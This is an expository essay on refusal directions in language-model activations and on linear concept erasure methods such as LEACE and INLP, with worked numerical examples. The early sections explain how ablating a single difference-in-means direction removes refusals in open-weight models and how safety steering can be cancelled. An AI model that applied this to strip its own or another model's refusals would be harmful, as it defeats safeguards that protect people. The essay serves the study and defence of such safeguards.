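# Why low-dimensional safety interventions can be undone by low-dimensional attacks

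## Directions in activation space and the safeguards that rely on them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them over many steps to predict what text comes next. Developers train most chat models further to refuse requests for help with serious harm. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that each had a single direction in its activations, out of thousands, whose removal sharply reduced refusals. A safeguard that works through one or a few directions is low-dimensional, and an attack on it can be low-dimensional too.

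Fairness researchers had already studied a similar operation. An engineer who worries that a hiring model uses applicants' gender can try to delete gender from the numbers the model works with. Computer scientists have worked out what such a deletion guarantees, what information survives it and who can recover that information. Their results also apply to refusal, except that the person deleting the concept is now the attacker.

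### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, at every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It takes the vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it out as

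h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

h(0) is the token's starting vector. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part, a small network inside the layer, transforms the information at each token separately. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the algebra but doesn't change the overall description much.

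Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues report that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything on their own, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. If the stream carries a concept in some simple form, the place to look for it is therefore a direction, meaning a unit vector that combines many of the numbers in fixed proportions.

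### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions comes from earlier work on word vectors, where adding a fixed offset for gender to the vector for "king" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models place the days of the week around a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. The weak version is not in doubt, but it reveals little about any particular concept, so researchers have to test whether refusal is represented as a direction.

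Whether a model appears to represent a concept linearly depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters trained linear probes, small classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to predict what stood on each square. Probes for "black or white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" on the same model reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its colour. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A "refusal direction" is thus shorthand for the direction that some contrast between prompts picks out at some point in one model.

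The usual way to find the direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless prompts.

### A small example

Suppose a model's activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and that four prompts gave the values below.

| Prompt | Activation | Projection on the direction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (6, 3, 4) | 6 | (2.4, −1.8, 4) |
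| Harmful B | (4, 7, −2) | 8 | (−0.8, 0.6, −2) |
| Harmless C | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Harmless D | (4, 2, 1) | 4 | (1.6, −1.2, 1) |

The harmful mean is (5, 5, 1) and the harmless mean is (2, 1, 1). Their difference is r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing r by 5 gives the direction, the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The projection of an activation x on r̂ measures how far x extends in that direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which for prompt A is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 6. A probe that labels a prompt harmful when its projection exceeds 5 classifies all four prompts correctly.

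Directional ablation removes that component and leaves the rest:

x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂

where r̂ᵀx is the projection. For prompt A the component is 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 4.8, 0), and taking it away leaves (2.4, −1.8, 4). Every prompt now has a projection of zero, so the probe returns the same answer for all of them. The two class means have also merged, at (0.8, −0.6, 1). That coincidence of means is what the main theorem on linear erasure turns on.

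Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing it. Adding r to the harmless mean gives exactly the harmful mean, and Arditi and colleagues found that the corresponding addition in real models made them refuse innocent requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Subtracting r is cruder than ablation, which removes only each activation's own component along the direction. Subtraction shifts every prompt's activation by the same amount, so A would drop from 6 to 1 along the direction and C from 0 to −5.

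In matrix form, ablation multiplies x by I − r̂r̂ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Every column of r̂r̂ᵀ is a multiple of r̂, so the edit acts along one direction and has rank one. Removing k independent directions is an edit of rank k. Arditi and colleagues show that applying the projection to the model's weights has the same effect as ablation. Because rank counts independent directions rather than parameters, this may alter a great many parameters while still being a rank-one edit to each matrix. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and the edit leaves every direction perpendicular to r̂ unchanged, which helps explain why the edited models kept most of their other abilities.

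### Who can edit a model

All of this requires access to a model's activations or its weights, the parameters it learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges models on a scale of access, from those that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users of a hosted model send text and get text back. They may still find a prompt that gets past refusal, but they cannot average activations or edit the residual stream. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, which changes the weights, but only through the host's service.

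Anyone with an open-weight model can read every activation, change every parameter, and retry an attack as often as their hardware allows. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending refusal against directional attacks, describes a defender who acts once, before release, without ever seeing the attacker's prompts, and an attacker who works offline on the finished model. A host can add input filters, rate limits and monitoring, and can cut off users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer may ship filters with open weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

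Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report was downloaded over three million times a month. If someone stole a closed model's weights, its developer could not recall them either, although no publicly confirmed case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

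Attackers with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it as well as use directional attacks. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and the realistic aim is to make tampering laborious. Low-dimensional safeguards look weak by that measure, because the rank-one edit that Arditi and colleagues studied takes less effort than the fine-tuning defenders already faced. It needs neither gradient-based training nor examples of harmful answers.

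### Three kinds of safeguard

Refusal is a safeguard that depends on the presence of a signal along a direction in the residual stream. The signal marks a request as one to decline, and later layers act on it. The model may be able to answer the request anyway, so an attacker gains by removing the signal.

In unlearning, the developer trains or edits a model to suppress its knowledge of some topic, typically a hazardous one. An attacker then tries to recover that knowledge. Whether this is possible depends on whether the method destroyed the knowledge or only blocked access to it, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge has proved hard to remove once a model has learned it. If the knowledge remains and a few directions suppress it, undoing their effect may be enough to recover it.

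Safety steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. *Self-Guard* (2026), a defence for models that reason at length before answering, measures how safety-oriented prompts shift the model's average activations on harmful requests, then adds a multiple of that shift during use. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use a conditional version. They computed a direction from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant persona. They adjust an activation only when it leaves its normal range along that direction, pushing it back to the edge of the range. In their tests, this method, which they call activation capping, reduced harmful and bizarre responses without degrading capabilities.

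An added vector is easy to cancel in principle. If a defender adds any multiple of r and an attacker then ablates r̂, the result is the same as if the defender had added nothing. In the small example, adding r to prompt C gives (3, 4, 1), and ablation returns (0, 0, 1). With open weights, the attacker may not even need to ablate, because the code that runs the model usually applies the steering, and a user can leave that code out. Steering is better suited to hosted models, where the host controls every run. Even there, it can weaken safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) deals with vectors that a developer adds for an unrelated purpose but that overlap with the directions refusal depends on, which makes the steered model easier to attack.

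### What "low-dimensional" describes

"Low-dimensional" can describe the number of directions that carry a model's information about a concept, the number one must change to control the behaviour, or the rank of the smallest edit that removes it. People often switch between these meanings, but the three numbers can differ.

Lu and colleagues show that a behavior can be controlled through fewer dimensions than the model uses to represent it. They extracted vectors for several hundred characters in three models and needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation among them. Yet one axis was enough to change how readily a model gave up its assistant persona. Refusal may be similar. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a direction that steers refusal does not show that it is the model's whole representation of refusal, and *Safety Cost of Steering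 Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* treats refusal as occupying a larger subspace. The size of that subspace may also depend on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can raise the effective number of directions and make ablation less effective.

A successful rank-one attack shows that a small edit can remove a model's refusals, but it doesn't show how many directions the model uses to represent harmfulness. A model could encode harmfulness along fifty directions and still stop refusing after a rank-one edit, if the layers that produce refusals all depend on one of those directions.

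### Erasure with the roles reversed

In fairness work, the defender erases a concept from a model's representations. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier, with the aim of preventing classifiers from using attributes such as gender or race. The edit succeeds if it achieves guardedness, which means that no predictor in a given family can use the edited representation to beat a constant guess. The attacker is anyone who trains a predictor to recover gender from the edited vectors, and the defence fails if the edit leaves information that lets them do so.

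With refusal, the attacker performs the erasure and the defender hopes it fails. Brugere and colleagues observe that applying standard linear erasure to refusal would delete the refusal behaviour itself, so a defence must get some other structure in the model to carry refusal. This defender needs the kind of leakage that would count as a failure in fairness work. Unlearning resembles fairness work, because the defender suppresses information and the attacker recovers it.

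The table gives an example of leakage. After ablation, no linear boundary separates the two harmful prompts from the two harmless ones. But the third number is 4 or −2 for the harmful prompts and 1 for both harmless ones, so a predictor that used its distance from 1 would still classify all four correctly. This remaining information would be a problem for someone trying to hide gender, but it is a possible backup for someone protecting refusal.

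It is only a possible one, because the reversal is not exact. In both settings the attacker moves last. The fairness attacker can look at the erased vectors, collect labels and train a new predictor to exploit whatever is left. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this after release. The later layers must already respond to the surviving information when the attacker makes the edit, so the developer has to train them to do so in advance, against directions the attacker has yet to choose.

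## What linear erasure guarantees

Fairness researchers proved a narrow but exact guarantee. For a concept with two values, deleting a single direction, the difference in means, is enough to achieve guardedness against linear predictors. The result took about seven years to reach, partly because early methods deleted other directions.

### From a gender direction to repeated projection

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a word embedding, which assigns every word one fixed vector, in this case with 300 dimensions and learned from Google News text. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction explained most of the variation in the ten differences. They then projected that direction out of the vectors for words that ought to be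 neutral, such as "nurse", and kept it in words such as "queen". Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be gender stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

People had chosen those ten pairs, and a classifier could still use other directions to predict gender. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses trained classifiers to find the directions instead. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats this on what is left until new classifiers do no better than guessing. They tested it on the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. Before any directions were removed, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Removing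 ten hand-picked pair directions reduced its accuracy to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4% and 35 rounds to 49.3%.

From this, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions in the embedding. Later work suggests that many of those rounds were needed only because of how INLP picks its directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the gender experiments with mean projection, which projects out the difference in means. One projection did what took INLP 10–15 rounds. INLP had also improved the embedding's agreement with human ratings of word similarity, while mean projection had not. But adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvement, so the improvement had little to do with gender.

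They attribute INLP's inefficiency to its classifier. They analysed a support vector machine, which places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes. Only the points nearest the boundary determine that gap. If most points lie elsewhere, removing the classifier's direction can leave most of the two classes well separated.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found a related problem when the predictor is a linear regression. They modeled erasure as a game between a predictor and a projection chosen to make it fail. For linear regression, they showed that the optimal projection removes a single direction, given by the covariance between the representation and the label. INLP instead removes the regression's weight vector, which generally points in a different direction because regression adjusts for correlations among the features.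 For classification, they had no exact solution and proposed R-LACE, which searches for a good projection using gradient steps.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from Shao, Ziser and Cohen's *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), also starts from covariance. It builds a matrix of the covariances between each entry of the representation and each entry of the label. It then uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into ranked directions, to find and delete the directions in the representation that vary most with the label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) still classes INLP and R-LACE as predictive erasure methods and LEACE as a covariance-based one.

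### Equal means and linear predictors

*LEACE* supplied the theorem that explains these results. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, and a predictor's expected loss is its average over the data. A representation linearly guards a concept if, under every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. The theorem states that the following three conditions are equivalent:

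1. The representation linearly guards the concept.
2. Every class has the same mean vector.
3. Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. For example, if the right answer is 1 and the loss is squared error, predictions of 0 and 1 have an average loss of 0.5, while their average, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25.

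Now take any linear predictor f(x) = b + Wx and consider the examples in class z, whose mean is μ_z. By Jensen's inequality,

average loss in class z ≥ loss of the average prediction in class z

Because f is linear, its average prediction in the class is its prediction at the class mean, b + Wμ_z. If every class has the same mean μ, this average is b + Wμ for every class. So f's expected loss is at least as high as that of a predictor that always outputs b + Wμ, which cannot beat the best constant predictor. Since f could be any linear predictor, no linear predictor can beat the best constant one.

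For the other direction, suppose the means differ. It is enough to find one convex loss under which some linear predictor beats every constant. Take logistic regression on two classes, labelled 0 and 1, where a share p of the examples belongs to class 1. The best constant predictor assigns probability p to everything. If we now give the predictor a small weight vector w, its expected loss changes at the rate

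−w · Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p) w · (μ₁ − μ₀)

where X is the representation and Z the label. Choosing w to point along μ₁ − μ₀ makes this negative, so a small step in that direction lowers the loss. The only case in which no step helps is μ₁ = μ₀.

The same line gives the third condition. The covariance between the representation and a binary label equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so it is zero exactly when the means are equal. With more classes, the covariance with the indicator of class j is that class's share of the data times the difference between its mean and the overall mean, so the same argument applies. *MidSteer* (2026) starts its theory of steering from this equivalence because it replaces a condition on all linear predictors with a condition on a single matrix.

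### Why a binary concept needs only one direction

An affine edit multiplies each vector by a matrix P and adds a constant. The constant shifts both class means equally, so it does not affect the difference between them. P maps the original difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ to Pδ, so the edited means coincide exactly when Pδ = 0. A rank-one edit can do this. EleutherAI, where the lead author of the LEACE paper worked, describes neutralising the difference in means as necessary and sufficient for linearly erasing a binary concept.

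Linearly erasing a concept with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions, because the differences between the class means and the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero. In a test in *LEACE* on 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early language model, the LEACE method reduced the rank of the representation by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

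Among the earlier methods, mean projection satisfies the condition Pδ = 0 by construction, and so does SAL if it removes every direction with nonzero covariance. Directional ablation of refusal, when it uses a difference in means, is mean projection applied to harmful and harmless prompts. INLP's first projection usually fails the condition because δ has a component outside the classifier's direction. The ten hand-picked pairs presumably failed for the same reason, since words associated with men and words associated with women differ on average in more ways than "he" and "she" do.

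In an apparent exception, Shao and colleagues found that removing SAL's first direction left gender classification perfect, and that accuracy fell to 50.2% only after they removed a second. This is probably because their formula assumes vectors with an overall mean of zero. If the word vectors share a large common mean, the first direction will mostly capture that mean and the second will capture the difference between the classes.

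### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy Pδ = 0, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that gives the smallest mean squared distance between original and edited vectors. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_c W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the data's covariance matrix. P_c is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariances between representation and label. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a form of inverse that exists even when some directions have no variance. Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean and whitens the result, so that every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate. It then picks out the part that covaries with the label, converts it back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from x.

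The edit should reconstruct what it removes using everything that does not covary with the label. Perpendicular directions in ordinary coordinates can still be correlated, so one can carry information about the other. Whitening removes these correlations, so an orthogonal projection in whitened coordinates gives the best linear reconstruction.

For a binary concept the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

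where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, assumed invertible. The numerator measures x along Σ⁻¹δ, which is the direction of a linear regression trained to predict the concept. The edit then subtracts a multiple of δ. Mean projection measures along δ and subtracts along δ. INLP with linear regression measures along Σ⁻¹δ and subtracts along the same direction, which is why it can leave the means apart.

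### A worked example

Suppose two equally likely classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the covariance matrix within each class is [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The two coordinates are strongly correlated within each class, but only the first coordinate's mean differs between classes. The difference in means is δ = (2, 0).

Mean projection deletes the first coordinate:

(x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂)

LEACE needs the covariance of all the data together. The gap between the class means adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so the full matrix is Σ = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Whitening sends the direction (1, 0) to (0.80, −0.30). The edit removes that direction and keeps the one perpendicular to it, which is (0.30, 0.80). Unwhitening turns this into (0.69, 0.86), a multiple of (0.8, 1), so every edited vector lies on the line through (0.8, 1):

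(x₁, x₂) → (0.8x₂, x₂)

0.8 is the slope from regressing x₁ on x₂. LEACE therefore replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, which contains no information about the class because x₂ has mean zero in both classes. For the input (1.5, 1), mean projection returns (0, 1) and LEACE returns (0.8, 1).

The table compares these edits with one round of INLP. The last column assumes that both classes follow normal distributions.

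| Edit | Result | Distance between class means | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| INLP, one round | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | 1.25 | 0.83 | 68% |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0 | 1.36 | 50% |

The first round of INLP changes the data least but leaves some linear information about the concept. A second round would remove it, but would also delete everything else, since the example has only two dimensions.

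Mean projection and LEACE preserve the same information, because both outputs depend only on x₂. A new classifier trained on either output would do equally well. The choice between them matters when the downstream components aren't retrained, as with the later layers of a language model. If those layers use x₁ for something unrelated to the concept, mean projection always gives them zero, whereas LEACE gives them a reasonable estimate of x₁.

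*LEACE* reports how large the difference can be in practice. The experiment erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, then measured how well they predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.69 both unedited and after the removal of the same number of random directions. It scored 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL, which projects orthogonally. The SAL score is worse than the 2.90 that comes from ignoring context and guessing tokens by their overall frequency. Both methods removed part-of-speech information, so much of the damage from SAL must have come from the other information it removed.

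Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector. In the example it turns (0, 1), which has length 1, into (0.8, 1), which has length 1.28. At certain layers of some models this growth compounded until the computation broke down, and the experimenters had to blend LEACE with the orthogonal projection to stop it. The blend still guards the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that send δ to zero also sends δ to zero.

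The smallest overall edit does not necessarily protect any particular ability. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates how removing one direction affects another that overlaps with it. If the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, an orthogonal projection shrinks the second direction to √(1 − ρ²) of its original length, which is 60% at ρ = 0.8. Another linear edit could remove the first direction and preserve the second exactly, but it would have to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or 1.67 in this example, and that factor grows without limit as the two directions approach each other. In the gender experiment in *LEACE*, the loss was small. A classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies fell from 79.3% to 77.3% accuracy after the edit.

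### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers loss, but a predictor can have high accuracy even when its loss is no lower than a constant's. Suppose nine in ten members of class A have the value 1 and the tenth has −9, while nine in ten members of class B have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both means are zero, so this one-number representation linearly guards the class. Yet the rule "positive means A" is right 90% of the time. Jensen's inequality does not rule this out, because the error rate counts every mistake equally, however extreme the score, and so is not a convex loss. Under a convex loss, any weight that reduces the loss on each of the nine ordinary members increases it nine times as much, to first order, on the outlier.

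Earlier papers had used "guarded" in the stricter sense. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues defined it to mean that no linear classifier can do better than guessing the majority class. By that standard, removing a single direction may not be enough. Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that for some sets of n points in d dimensions, the best linear classifier still misclassifies at most on the order of n/d points after any single direction is removed, which is a tiny share when d is in the thousands. These sets are worst cases, and on real word vectors mean projection did about as well as INLP at defeating linear classifiers. But the claim that a binary concept needs only one direction is a theorem only for loss. For accuracy, it is an empirical finding that could fail on another dataset.

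A loss close to that of random guessing can be just as misleading. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier on balanced data that always gives the right answer a probability slightly above one half. It is never wrong, even though its loss is almost the same as that of a coin flip.

These gaps affect how to check an erasure. The usual test is to train a new linear probe on the edited vectors and see whether it beats chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully trained logistic probe must output a constant on the data used to fit LEACE, so its chance-level performance there provides no evidence about new data. The paper also notes that a linear score can still help rank members of two classes when the class means are equal. In the example with outliers, a random member of class A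 has a higher value than a random member of class B 81% of the time.

The guarantee does not automatically hold on new data, because the edit equalises the means of the sample used to compute it. If the estimated difference in means is off by an angle θ from the true one, mean projection leaves a fraction sin θ of the true difference in place, which is about 17% for an error of ten degrees. Small samples and changes in the kind of text make such errors larger. Ravfogel and colleagues' 2020 paper therefore assumes a large training set drawn from the same distribution as the data to be edited. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to biographies, linear classifiers could still predict gender slightly better than the majority guess, by at most 2%.

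The theorem also covers only linear predictors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Even a linear predictor may recover gender within a subgroup, such as people who share a profession.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the edited layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn any remaining nonlinear trace of the concept into a new difference in means, which a linear probe could read. Fitting an eraser for each layer of the unedited model and then applying them all together may also fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Concept scrubbing, the procedure in *LEACE*, therefore edits the layers in order. It fits and applies an eraser at one layer, runs the edited activations through to the next, and recomputes the means and covariances there.

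## What can still be recovered after linear erasure

Suppose one coordinate, b, remains after linear erasure. In class A, b is +3 for half the examples and −3 for the other half. In class B, it is +1 for half and −1 for the other half. Both classes have a mean of zero, so by the equal-means theorem no linear predictor has a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. But b² is 9 in class A and 1 in class B, so squaring b separates the classes perfectly. Information about an erased concept that a nonlinear probe can still recover is called nonlinear leakage.

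Even a linear rule can partly predict the class. The rule "b above 2 means A" correctly classifies half of class A and all of class B, so it is right 75% of the time. The theorem allows this because it limits loss, not accuracy.

A neural network with two hidden units is enough to recover the class from b. One unit outputs b when b is positive, the other outputs −b when b is negative, and their sum is |b|, which is 3 in class A and 1 in class B. The class means now differ, so a linear probe on this sum would succeed. This example does not show whether the later layers of a language model use such leftover information to refuse.

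Another linear edit would not help much. It multiplies b by the same factor in both classes, so it can remove the difference between them only by setting b to zero. That also deletes the sign of b, which is unrelated to the class and might be useful for something else.

### Early recovery experiments

Before anyone had proved the equal-means theorem, fairness researchers had already found that information could remain after attempts to remove it. A popular method at the time was adversarial training, in which an encoder, the part of a network that turns text into a vector, learned a task while a second network, the adversary, tried to predict a protected attribute from the same vector. The training procedure reversed the adversary's gradients before passing them to the encoder, so the encoder learned to make the adversary fail.

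Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on tweets. They trained the encoder to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's gender, age and race, using dialect (African-American or Standard American English) as a proxy for race. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets.

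In the sentiment task, the attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, even though the adversary's accuracy of 49.0% after 50 passes through the data looked like complete removal. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in all four settings.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
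| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age. A larger adversary, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once each helped somewhat, but none removed everything. This is probably because the encoder only has to defeat the adversary it currently faces, while an attacker can train for as long as needed on vectors that no longer change. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, notes that Barrett and colleagues challenged the conclusion in 2019.

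Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two sets of "debiased" word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the first by projecting out a gender direction. The second came from a method that pushed gender into a single coordinate during training, so that users could drop it. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female in the original vectors and used a standard clustering algorithm to split them into two groups without labels. The groups matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy for the first set and 85.6% for the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively.

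Their explanation is that removing one direction hardly changes how similar most pairs of words are. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring model could learn to prefer one cluster of words to another without using any explicitly gendered word.

Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered was probably linear information that a better choice of direction would have removed. Neither method had made the class means equal, and a linear classifier could still predict gender accurately after hand-picked directions were removed. Their results therefore do not establish nonlinear leakage.

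Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeated the word-vector experiment with INLP and R-LACE, which do defeat linear classifiers, and then trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the resulting vectors. Nearly all the gender information survived in a form that linear classifiers could not use. After INLP, the linear classifier was 55.0% accurate and the nonlinear one 94.4%. After R-LACE, the figures were 53.8% and 92.5%.

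### Leakage through a later classifier

People often erase a concept because they want to train another classifier on what is left. An employer might erase gender from the vectors representing applicants' biographies, so that no linear classifier can read it from them, and then train a linear classifier to predict profession. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this kind of setup in their work on log-linear guardedness, where the predictors are log-linear models such as logistic regression. They found that whether the predicted professions can still reveal gender depends on the number of possible predictions.

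The leakage can be bounded when the first classifier has only two possible predictions. A binary linear classifier reveals only which side of a flat boundary each vector lies on. A second classifier that receives only this output can keep the two labels, swap them or map both to the same label. The two classifiers together are therefore no more powerful than a single linear classifier, which guardedness already limits.

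Suppose two groups are equally large and no linear classifier identifies a person's group more than two percentage points better than chance. The bound then implies that any binary linear classifier trained on the vectors selects members of the two groups at rates that differ by at most four points. This holds even if the groups are split very unevenly between the two professions.

The proof requires a stricter form of guardedness than LEACE provides. The stricter form covers predictors that round every probability to one of two fixed values, so their loss depends only on how many examples they classify correctly. The coordinate b satisfies the equal-means condition but not this stricter form, because the binary label "b is above 2" applies only to members of class A and so reveals information about the class.

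The predictions of a linear classifier with three or more labels can reveal the erased class completely. The classifier computes one linear score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose three labels have scores −b, 2 and b, where b is ±3 in one class and ±1 in the other. The first label wins when b is −3, the third wins when b is 3, and the middle label wins when b is −1 or 1. The chosen label therefore reveals the class perfectly even though every score is linear in b, because picking the largest score is a nonlinear step.

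Ravfogel and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one class occupies the top-right and bottom-left quadrants and the other class occupies the remaining two. A four-label classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the class. They prove that the same construction works whenever linear boundaries can divide the data into regions that each contain only one class. A language model can recover linearly erased information in a similar way, because it turns the next-token scores from its final linear layer into a choice among many tokens. Earlier papers had argued that a final linear layer could not recover this information, which is true of the scores alone.

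One experiment tested whether a classifier's predicted labels can reveal gender after R-LACE has removed it from vector representations of biographies. For 15 random pairs of professions, ordinary binary classifiers leaked much less gender information than the original vectors contained. But when classifiers were trained specifically to reveal gender through their labels, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it. A normal profession classifier isn't trained to do this and would presumably leak less, so the experiment shows only that linear erasure cannot rule out the leak.

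### Neighbours with opposite labels

Linear projection can also add information about the labels to the dataset used to fit it. Johansson's proof uses mean projection, which makes the two class means identical. Removing one example from the projected data moves its own class's mean away from it and leaves the other class's mean unchanged, so the example is now closer to the other class's mean.

Suppose two classes both have a mean of 0 after projection, and one of them has ten members, including one at 3. If that member is left out, the other nine have a mean of −1/3. The left-out member is then 3⅓ from the mean of its own class and 3 from the mean of the other class. A classifier that assigns each example to the nearest mean will misclassify it, along with every other example that does not lie exactly on its class mean. In Johansson's experiments with mean projection, the accuracy of this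 leave-one-out test was always exactly zero.

Zero accuracy on a two-class problem is as informative as 100%, since one can reverse the answers. Johansson found a similar pattern with INLP on product reviews labelled positive or negative. After a few rounds, classifiers scored far below chance on held-out parts of the projected dataset. An example's nearest neighbour also tended to have the opposite label. Johansson then used an anti-clustering algorithm, which groups dissimilar examples together, and often recovered the original labels perfectly. The effect was strongest when the vectors had many more dimensions than the dataset had examples. It appeared even when the vectors were random noise with arbitrary labels, so the projection itself must have added the label information to the data.

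The practical danger arises only when someone fits a projection on a whole dataset and then publishes that dataset. Johansson notes that fitting the projection on separate data avoids the problem. The experiments also show that the distance between the two groups' distributions can be a misleading measure of erasure. A standard measure of that distance fell steadily over the rounds of INLP while the labels became easier to recover.

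### Conditional leakage

In the examples so far, the attacker looks for an attribute across a whole population. An attacker who knows each person's diagnosis, for example, may also look for the attribute among people with the same diagnosis. He et al. studied this for image embeddings, the vectors that a trained vision model computes from pictures. Hospitals can share embeddings instead of images so that others can train a classifier for an agreed task.

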